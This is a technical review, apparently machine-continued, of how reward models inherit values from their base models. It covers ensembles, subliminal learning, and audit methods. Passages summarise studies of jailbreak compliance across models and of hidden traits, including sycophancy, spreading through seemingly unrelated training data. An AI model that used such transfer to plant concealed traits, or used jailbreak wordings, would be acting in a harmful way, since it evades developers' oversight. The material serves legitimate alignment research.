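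Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used best-of-N selection, in which each reward model chose its top-scoring response from up to 64 per prompt, and had the other reward models score that choice. Reward models fine-tuned from a different pretrained copy gave it significantly lower scores than those fine-tuned from the same copy. The gap remained in larger models.

Some drop in score is inevitable, because a response that ranks first among many has often scored too high by luck. But reward models trained from the same pretrained copy repeated part of the overestimate. That part evidently came from the starting weights, and training on the comparisons did not remove it.

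When choosing among 16 responses, two reward models built from different copies picked different ones more than half the time, on both comparison tasks and at every model size. Random picks would differ about 94% of the time, so the models still had much in common. Some disagreements may have been between responses of nearly equal quality.

### Underspecification

Eisenstein and colleagues call reward models underspecified when they perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. For a linear head on fixed features, a comparison constrains the head's weights w only through

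w · [h(z⁺) − h(z⁻)]

where h(z⁺) and h(z⁻) are the features of the chosen and rejected responses. Adding a vector that is at right angles to all these differences leaves every training prediction unchanged, but it can change the score of a new response.

Suppose the chosen response in every comparison is one unit more polite and one unit more detailed than the rejected one. The data then determine only the sum of the weights on politeness and detail. Weights of 2 and 0 fit exactly as well as weights of 0 and 2, but the first pair favors a polite, vague answer over a blunt, detailed one, and the second pair does the opposite. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between the two pairs.

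Chance differences in pretraining can settle which qualities a reward model favors most. If the model's head starts at zero and the features stay fixed, gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the chosen and rejected responses. One pretraining run might represent politeness with numbers twice as large as those for detail. Politeness would then have four times the influence on the score, because both its weight and its values would be twice as large. Another run might do the reverse. A new fine-tuning seed changes the head's initial weights and the order of the comparisons but not the inherited features, which would explain why reward models from the same pretrained copy agree more than those from different copies.

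Training a chatbot against a reward model makes reward models disagree more, because it moves the chatbot towards responses unlike those in the comparisons the reward models were trained on. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower between reward models from different pretrained copies than between those from the same copy.

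### What ensembles can remove

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. To see why the choice of seeds matters, suppose the error in a score is the sum of three independent parts: one shared by every model, with variance S; one from the pretraining run, with variance P; and one from the fine-tuning run, with variance F.

| Reward model | Variance of the error | If S = P = F = 1 |
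|---|---|---|
| Single model | S + P + F | 3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretrained copy | S + P + F/5 | 2.2 |
| Five pretrained copies | S + P/5 + F/5 | 1.4 |

The experiments showed the same order. Summaries chosen by 3-billion-weight reward models beat those of the unassisted language model 85.3% of the time for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it might have shared the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with a PaLM 2 model that had not seen the comparisons as the judge. Ensembles across pretraining seeds again did best on summaries. On assistant replies, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

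Neither kind of ensemble reduces S, the error that all members share. After reinforcement learning, about half the assistant's replies contained lists, both for the ensemble across pretraining seeds and for three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. On the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and ensembles helped little.

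These shared leanings did not necessarily come from the feedback. Labelers preferred slightly longer summaries, so the comparisons could explain the growth in length. But lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the comparisons did not directly favor them. The reward models might have associated lists with some other quality that labelers liked, or the association might come from pretraining text that all five copies shared. A test that changes only the seed can't distinguish these explanations.

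### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with reward models built on current language models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward heads on Gemma-2B-IT that disagreed on the same responses. But all ten heads used one frozen backbone, so these results don't show the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

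The closest recent evidence concerns which requests a chatbot refuses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used language models with 1 billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 corpora, with three seeds per corpus. They gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using two seeds for this later training, and measured how often each model complied with 3,212 harmful requests worded to get around its safety training.

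Two models from the same pretraining run complied with nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the corpus as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The corpus mattered more for how often a model complied overall, accounting for 49% of the variance in that rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run.

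If reward models behave similarly, chance may influence which word a model ranks first, while the pretraining text has more influence on its average leaning across many words. Chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of their language models.

Repeating a seed does not reproduce the starting weights either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. After identical safety training, the correlation among the three versions was only 0.844, because small differences in hardware computation accumulate during pretraining. Published sets of seeds also need checking, since Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that models released as having different initial weights had the same ones.

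### Subliminal learning

The starting weights also influence what a model learns from data that seem unrelated to its values. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

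1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining responses, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

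Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Zhang and Chen (2026) set out the theorem's first-order argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which extends the idea to quantum computing. The argument uses the same linear approximation as the neural tangent kernel.

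Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Take one output on an unrelated input, and let J be its gradient at θ₀. The teacher's change in weights changes that output by about J · Δ. A student that starts from θ₀ and takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output, with learning rate η and squared error, changes its weights by

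δ = η (J · Δ) J

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

δ · Δ = η (J · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, Δ. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so to first order the student's step either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

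In a toy example, a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both start at 0. Its trait score is θ₁ + θ₂, and its visible output is θ₁ − 3θ₂. The teacher's weights both rise to 0.1, so its trait score becomes 0.2 and its visible output −0.2. A student with the same starting weights takes one training step towards an output of −0.2, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its weights become −0.02 and 0.06, and its trait score rises to 0.04, even though it was trained only to match the teacher's visible output.

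Now suppose the student is a different model, whose trait score is still θ₁ + θ₂ but whose visible output is θ₁ + 3θ₂. The same target moves its weights to −0.02 and −0.06, so its trait score falls to −0.08. The teacher and student now have different J vectors, so the overlap is no longer a square and can have either sign.

### From one step to full training

The theorem covers only the student's first step. Zhang and Chen point out that later steps start from different weights, where the gradients may differ. In their experiments with small image classifiers, students learned less when the teacher had moved very far from the shared starting point.

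In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens during longer training. They trained a teacher network to recognize handwritten digits but left three extra outputs untrained. They then trained a student to match those three outputs, using only images of random noise. The student recognized digits with 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

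The student's updates were almost at right angles to those that would have taught it digits directly. The cosine between them averaged 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards learning digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs just as well. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists.

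In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues obtained 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student started from the same weights and 9.5% when they did not. Training only the backbone gave nearly the full effect, and training only the extra output layer gave none. This is relevant to reward models because giving a model a new head leaves its backbone in place.

### Transfer between different starting points

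Later experiments with language models show that a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't always necessary. Tang and colleagues varied the initial weights and the pretraining data separately, using Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with 1 billion. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred a certain animal, and each control trained on numbers from a teacher without this preference. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal. The figures in brackets are the median increases in probability among those students, in percentage points.

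| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Initial weights only | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Pretraining data only | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

Pythia models with shared pretraining data were trained on the same text in the same order, while OLMo models with shared data were trained on the same corpus. In both families, transfer was much stronger between copies of the same pretrained model. Sharing the random weights from before pretraining helped less, and in OLMo it gave no advantage over sharing nothing. The theorem is about the weights at the start of fine-tuning, and by then separate pretraining has moved the two models apart.

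Some of the transfer between different models may come from simple statistics. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect within a model in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Larger models also show a wide gap between students that share the teacher's base model and students that don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training students on 1 million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model to 59.8%, compared with 26.6% for a control. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, almost the same as its control.

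The effect is also fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral, even when teacher and student were the same model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It usually disappeared, too, when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so the effect does not require LoRA.

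### Hidden traits in preference feedback

Preference feedback can also transmit hidden traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen student models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge made to favor one animal scored each list, and each student trained only on its own lists and their scores. The student's preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and method. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from the other model family.

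An exception is when someone selects the comparisons with a trait in mind. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons by how much an instruction to be sycophantic made one model favor the chosen response. Training other models on these comparisons with DPO made them more sycophantic, and such effects carry over to students with different base models.

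None of these experiments trained a reward model, but they are another reason to doubt that the same comparisons affect every base model in the same way. Most of the Skywork comparisons come from ArmoRM, a Llama-based judge. If its choices contain hidden traces of its leanings, a reward model built on a closely related Llama model might absorb more of them than one built on Gemma. Researchers could test this by having a Llama-based judge and a Gemma-based judge label the same pairs of responses, then training reward models from both families on each set of labels.

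## Changing the feedback while keeping the base model

Two recent studies kept the base model the same, varied what it was trained on afterwards, and found that this later training can set a language model's stances. Both tested language models that answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. They do help explain why a base model's leanings survive some kinds of training and not others.

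### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through SFT and then preference training. At regular points in training, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. In a check of 100 answers, its classifications agreed with human judgment 92% of the time.

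SFT changed the stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks and answers, raised the neutral probability by only 0.01 but the probability of support by 0.15.

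The stances in the datasets matched these changes. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and classified 62% as refusals, which they attribute to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the replies. Much of the new neutrality may therefore be a reluctance to answer, learned from another language model rather than from human labelers.

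### Preference data with and without a value contrast

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preference data from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. The table shows the largest change in the average probability of any stance after training on UltraFeedback.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
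| DPO | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| SimPO | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

They describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift". That fits most of these figures, but a change of 0.27 is not negligible compared with the 0.38 from SFT.

They attribute this to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually express nearly the same stance. A stance that both responses share has little effect on the Bradley-Terry loss. If both responses support immigration and the labeler picks the clearer one, the comparison rewards clarity. SFT on the chosen response would instead make the whole response more probable, including its stance.

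To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another language model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive replies as chosen in one version of the dataset and the opposing replies as chosen in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the rewarded stance changed in the 3-billion-weight Llama model, starting from its WildChat version.

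| Algorithm | Immigration, support rewarded | Immigration, opposition rewarded | Abortion, support rewarded | Abortion, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

With DPO, the same starting model moved strongly towards support or opposition depending only on the labels. This is clear evidence that preference feedback can determine a model's stance when the comparisons are relevant to it.

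The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, which was 20 times the rate for the other two algorithms. PPO also had a larger effect on models that had learned from Alpaca. For instance, when the feedback rewarded opposition to immigration, the probability of opposition rose by 0.37. However, the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so at least one set is probably wrong.

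### Eleven mixtures of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback in smaller steps. They chose US survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

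The base models were pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each went through five training paths, which were SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Unless the experiment required otherwise, the earlier stages used a balanced mixture and only the last stage varied.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this case, and each receives a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

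A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two groups at random, with probabilities set by the mixture. Answers that matched that group's option received a reward between 0.7 and 1, and all others received 0.

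### Covered and uncovered questions

For half the survey questions, the training data contained 25 rewordings of each question. The other half never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues tested the models on both halves and counted how often each model's most probable answer matched either group's most common answer. The agreement score is the share of these matches that were with the first group's answer.

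On covered questions, the models exaggerated the mixture, favoring the larger group by more than its share of the training answers. Llama, for example, agreed with Democrats 72% of the time after SFT on 60% Democratic answers, and 26% of the time after SFT on 40%. When results were averaged across the mixtures, 44 of the 45 combinations of base model, group pair and training path showed this exaggeration.

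The scoring method explains part of the exaggeration. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would match the data exactly, but its agreement score would be 100%, because the score counts only the most probable answer. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank, most for SFT, but did not disappear. It was also much weaker when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

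Training had less effect on the uncovered questions, where agreement followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and then levelled off. The average distance from an even split was 30 to 37 percentage points on covered questions and 9 to 26 points on uncovered ones, depending on the base model and the pair of groups.

The base model also had a larger effect on the uncovered questions. The table shows the average agreement score across all mixtures and training paths. Since the mixtures are symmetric, a model with no leaning of its own should average about 50%.

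| Agreement with | Questions | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Covered | 50.3% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| Democrats | Uncovered | 50.5% | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| College graduates | Covered | 51.1% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| College graduates | Uncovered | 48.9% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Evangelical Protestants | Covered | 49.0% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| Evangelical Protestants | Uncovered | 52.6% | 42.9% | 49.3% |

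The three base models differ by at most 2.8 points on covered questions and by 5.2 to 9.7 points on uncovered ones. We would expect this from the kernel formula, because feedback largely determines the answers to the questions it covers, while the starting features influence how its effects spread to other questions. The evidence is modest because each row uses only 52 to 100 questions.

When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so more training on Democratic answers made a model look more Republican. This makes it doubtful that the models learned which opinions to prefer. They may instead have learned which option number went with each question. Bhatia and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because their models answered in free text.

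### Removing an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues next tested whether further training could remove a preference that earlier training had created. The table shows the results for two versions of Llama, one first trained by SFT on only Republican answers and the other on only Democratic ones. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 40% and 60%. The percentages in the table are the shares of Democratic answers in the second stage of training.

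| First preference | Second stage | Ends Republican | Ends neutral | Ends Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | SFT | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| Republican | DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| Republican | GRPO | 0–100% | Never | Never |
| Democratic | SFT | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| Democratic | DPO | 0–30% | Never | 40–100% |
| Democratic | GRPO | Never | 0–20% | 30–100% |

A second round of SFT removed the first preference completely, even with balanced data. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to remove it. The Republican model stayed Republican after GRPO, even when only Democratic answers were rewarded.

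The formula for DPO explains why balanced data don't remove a preference. If the Democratic answer wins a share p of the comparisons, the model that fits them best has

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where the odds are those of the Democratic answer over the Republican one. When p is 0.5, the factor is 1, so the best solution is to leave the model as it was. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose the starting model favors the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1. With 60% Democratic comparisons, the factor is about 58 and the Republican answer still leads by 17 to 1. With 70%, the factor is about 4,800 and the Democratic answer leads by almost 5 to 1. This invented example is close to the pattern in the table, although real training may stop before it reaches the best solution.

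GRPO has a different limitation, which is that it can only reinforce answers the model writes. If the model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 1%, a group of eight contains at least one such answer only about 8% of the time, and at 0.1%, only about 0.8% of the time. When all eight answers are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so it can't be the cause here.

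Paths that combined DPO and GRPO generally preserved more of the first preference. When DPO came first, no mixture in the last stage could produce equal agreement for 4 of the 11 starting versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. When GRPO came first, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so the effect of the order depends on the base model.

The learning rate is again a possible confounder. It was 0.0002 for SFT, 40 times the 0.000005 used for DPO and GRPO. The table therefore compares three typical training recipes, and SFT may erase preferences partly because it takes larger steps.

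An ordinary reward model has neither of the limitations of DPO and GRPO. Its loss contains no reference model, so if labelers split evenly between two responses, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, whatever they were before training. It also learns from every response in the dataset, including ones its base model would never write. On questions the feedback covers, reward model training should in this respect resemble SFT more than DPO or GRPO.

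Restoring a preference that a model no longer shows can be easier than giving it a new one, so two models with similar answers can evidently differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on 40 examples that favored the group each model agreed with less, using questions outside the test set. This switched 20% of the relevant answers in Qwen and 26% in OLMo when later training had kept the model's first preference, and 55% and 64% when later training had changed it.

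### LoRA, full fine-tuning and instruction-tuned models

Most of these runs used rank-64 LoRA, so the results might not hold for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues repeated the five paths with full fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using learning rates ten times lower. The overall pattern was the same, and the exaggeration was somewhat stronger. They did not repeat the tests of removing a preference, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning would erase an old preference more easily.

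They also repeated the party experiments starting from instruction-tuned versions of the three base models. After SFT, the agreement scores differed from the originals by 2 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The differences were larger when training included DPO or GRPO.

The instruction-tuned models already had leanings before this training began. On uncovered party questions, for example, instruction-tuned Llama was 12.7 points away from an even split, compared with 3.5 for pretrained Llama after balanced SFT. Liu and colleagues suggest that these leanings may explain the larger differences. If so, the leanings still had an effect after balanced SFT, which came first in every path with DPO or GRPO.

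### Distillation

Feedback can also pass on values that aren't evident from its subject matter. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers (distillation). The smaller models' opinions moved toward those of the models that wrote the answers, even though the questions didn't ask for opinions.

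The effect was small. The teachers' agreement scores on covered questions differed by 62.8 points on average, but their students' scores differed by only 3.6 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo. Unlike in most cases of subliminal learning, the transfer was not strongest between models of the same family.

A habit of choosing certain option numbers probably contributed to the transfer. On the common-sense questions, two teachers with opposite leanings differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1. Some transfer also occurred with lettered options and written solutions, so option numbers can't account for all of it.

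### Narrow and broad effects of alignment training

The same difference between covered and uncovered cases appears when developers try to give a chatbot good values. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic describes training its Claude models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits of their behavior. Training on material much less like the test had broader effects. This material included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), stories about AIs that behave well, and conversations in which Claude advises a person facing a dilemma.

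Anthropic also tested whether these gains survive further training. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the company trained several versions of a small Claude model on different documents, then gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout. Bhatia and colleagues found something similar with ordinary preference data, which also didn't erase the differences between starting points.

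### Why a leaning can persist

These experiments suggest three reasons why a leaning might survive feedback. The comparisons may contain too little contrast on the value in question, as in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The training method may preserve the leaning, as DPO does with balanced data, or take steps too small to change it. Or the starting weights may make the leaning hard to change even with relevant feedback and an effective method.

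We can't tell these explanations apart just by observing that a preference persists. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 language models and argue that ordinary alignment training fails to overwrite some of the models' preferences. But they compared the models' answers with those of people in many countries, which doesn't show what feedback each model received or whether that feedback contradicted its preferences.

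The gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models may persist because the chosen and rejected responses in the Skywork data rarely differ in agency or communion. Bhatia and colleagues' method could test this by measuring how often they do. This weak contrast would explain why the feedback didn't close the gap, but Llama's initial leaning towards agency and Gemma's towards communion would still have to come from the starting weights.

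## How to audit a reward model for inherited values

An auditor can score responses with a finished reward model to find out whether it favors, for example, independence over family ties. The auditor can't tell from these scores whether the preference came from the starting weights or the feedback, because either source can produce the same scores. Finding the source requires comparing the model with something else, such as its own starting point or versions trained from other weights or on other feedback.

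A leaning is inherited to the extent that it changes when only the starting weights change, and learned to the extent that it changes when only the feedback changes. A single leaning can be both inherited and learned.

### SEAL: measuring what a reward model rewards

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured which qualities a reward model rewards and where its scores conflict with its training data. They studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, each with 435 million weights. The earlier model was trained on three datasets covering general language tasks, such as summarization. The later one was also trained on HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 comparisons.

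GPT-4 Turbo labeled the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were qualities that a model might learn to reward by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

r(t) = α_i + Σ β_τ · t(τ) + error

Here, t is one of the two texts in pair i, and t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The term α_i accounts for whatever the two texts share, such as the prompt. The coefficient β_τ is the feature imprint, the difference in reward between texts with and without feature τ when their other labeled features are the same.

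The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model agreed with the human labelers on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. The last column of the table covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one text.

| Earlier model agreed with labelers? | Later model agreed with labelers? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with labelers |
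|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 26% | 74% |
| No | No | 18% | 34% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 47% |

Revel and colleagues call the 26% of pairs in the last two rows "alignment resistance". Much of it may be noise in the data, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored neither text in 73% of all pairs. But where both reward models disagreed with the labelers, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models may represent helpfulness and harmlessness similarly, perhaps because of their pretraining data. They could not test this without access to that data.

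SEAL's "before" model is already a reward model, so the change in the harmlessness imprint shows the effect of adding HH-RLHF, but not how much of either model's scoring came from pretraining.

### Five tests of where a leaning came from

To look for inheritance, an auditor needs value probes that work on every model being compared. Word lists are convenient but need care. The agency and communion dictionary contains fragments such as "win*", which Christian and colleagues completed by hand because automatic completion would have counted "winter" and "wing" as agency words. Full replies are closer to what a reward model normally scores. For instance, the auditor could write two equally long and helpful answers to the same request for advice, one favoring independence and the other favoring family.

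The table lists five tests and what their results would suggest.

| Test | Points to inheritance | Points to learning | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the probes on the starting model and on saved checkpoints | The leaning is there at the start and persists | The leaning appears or grows during training | Starting weights and checkpoints |
| Retrain from a second base model on the same feedback | The leaning changes | The leaning stays the same | Comparisons, training settings and another base model |
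| Retrain from the same base model with the value contrast reversed | The leaning stays the same | The leaning reverses | Comparisons, training settings and starting weights |
| Freeze the backbone and train only the head | The leaning is the same as after full training | The leaning appears only after full training | Comparisons and starting weights |
| Score responses that the feedback does and doesn't cover | The leaning is stronger on uncovered responses | The leaning is stronger on covered responses | Comparisons and the finished model's scores |

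All five checks can mislead. A starting language model gives probabilities instead of scores, and the probability of a full reply also depends on its length and how ordinary its wording is. A new reward head's first scores are partly random, so the auditor needs checkpoints from very early in training. A preference that grows during training may still come from the starting weights, because the same comparisons can push different base models in different directions, as they seem to have done with Qwen.

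Retraining the reward model from a second base model reveals only differences between the two base models. If the leaning remains, it may still come from web text that both base models learned from. If it changes, the auditor should check that both reward models are about equally accurate, since the same learning rate may suit one base model better than the other. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much the results differ by chance.

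For the reversal test, the auditor should swap the labels only in comparisons where the two responses differ in the value of interest. Swapping every label would also teach the model to prefer wrong answers. If the data contain few such comparisons, the auditor has to write new ones, as Bhatia and colleagues did. The test shows whether feedback can change the model's leaning, but not whether the original feedback created it.

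A complete reversal can also hide the base model's role, because a lazily trained model whose scores start at zero would reverse completely regardless of its base model's associations.

The frozen-backbone test takes the least compute of any kind of retraining, but even if its result matches the fully trained model's, the two models may still use different features. The new head also learns from the comparisons, so a leaning in the frozen version can still depend on the feedback. Repeating the test with the value contrast reversed would show how much the leaning depends on it.

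The hard part of the coverage test is deciding what counts as covered. A search for similar wording would miss indirect effects, such as when comparisons about career advice change the score of "freedom". Stronger leanings on uncovered responses therefore suggest inherited values but don't prove them. The evidence is stronger if the leanings also differ between base models, as they did in Liu and colleagues' survey experiments.

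### Separating base, feedback and interaction effects

Training each of the two base models on both the original and the reversed feedback gives four reward models. In an invented example, an auditor trains base models A and B on two sets of feedback that differ only in comparisons between independence and family. Labelers choose independence in one set and family in the other. The table shows how much higher each model scores the independence reply than the family reply on new pairs, in standard deviations of that model's scores on a fixed set of ordinary responses.

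| Base model | Feedback favors independence | Feedback favors family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The table gives three effects:

- **Base effect:** 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. Starting from A instead of B moves the score towards independence by 1.0 on average.
- **Feedback effect:** 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4. Changing the feedback has a somewhat larger effect.
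- **Interaction:** (1.4 − 0.2) − (0.6 − (−1.0)) = −0.4. The feedback moves A by 1.2 and B by 1.6, so A responds less.

If the released reward model is the one in the top left, its score of 1.4 is the sum of the overall average (0.3), half the base effect (0.5), half the feedback effect (0.7) and a quarter of the interaction (−0.1). The base effect depends on the choice of B, so these parts are not fixed shares of the model's values. The overall average is also unexplained, since it could come from pretraining text that A and B share or from comparisons that both sets of feedback share.

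Sometimes the base model and the feedback affect the result only through their interaction. In the earlier example about life advice, one comparison put "love" ahead in one model and "freedom" ahead by the same amount in the other, and reversing the label would swap these results. The average effects of the base model and the feedback would both be zero, even though the base model and the label together determine which word wins.

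Real results can fall between these cases. Malik and colleagues' benchmark scores for Llama and Qwen, each trained on the Tulu or Skywork comparisons, form the same kind of table. The interaction is only 0.1 points for safety. For factuality it is 4.4 points, slightly larger than the average base effect of 4.1 but smaller than the average feedback effect of 10.7.

Interactions are harder to measure than base or feedback effects. Suppose each score in the invented table varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one run per cell, the standard error is 0.3 for the base and feedback effects but 0.6 for the interaction, so an interaction of −0.4 could easily be chance. Reducing that standard error to 0.2 would take nine runs per cell, or 36 reward models.

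The scale of the scores also matters, because longer training can enlarge all of a model's scores without changing its rankings. If A's scores were twice as large and the auditor hadn't adjusted for their spread, the interaction would be +0.8 instead of −0.4.

### Comparing a model's weights before and after training

Retraining is expensive, and some methods avoid it by comparing a fine-tuned model directly with its starting model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the starting weights from the final ones and use singular value decomposition to split the difference:

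ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each u_i is a direction in the layer's output, and σ_i measures how much training changed the matrix along it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 directions with the largest σ_i from each of two matrices per layer. They then look for texts that activate a direction unusually strongly.

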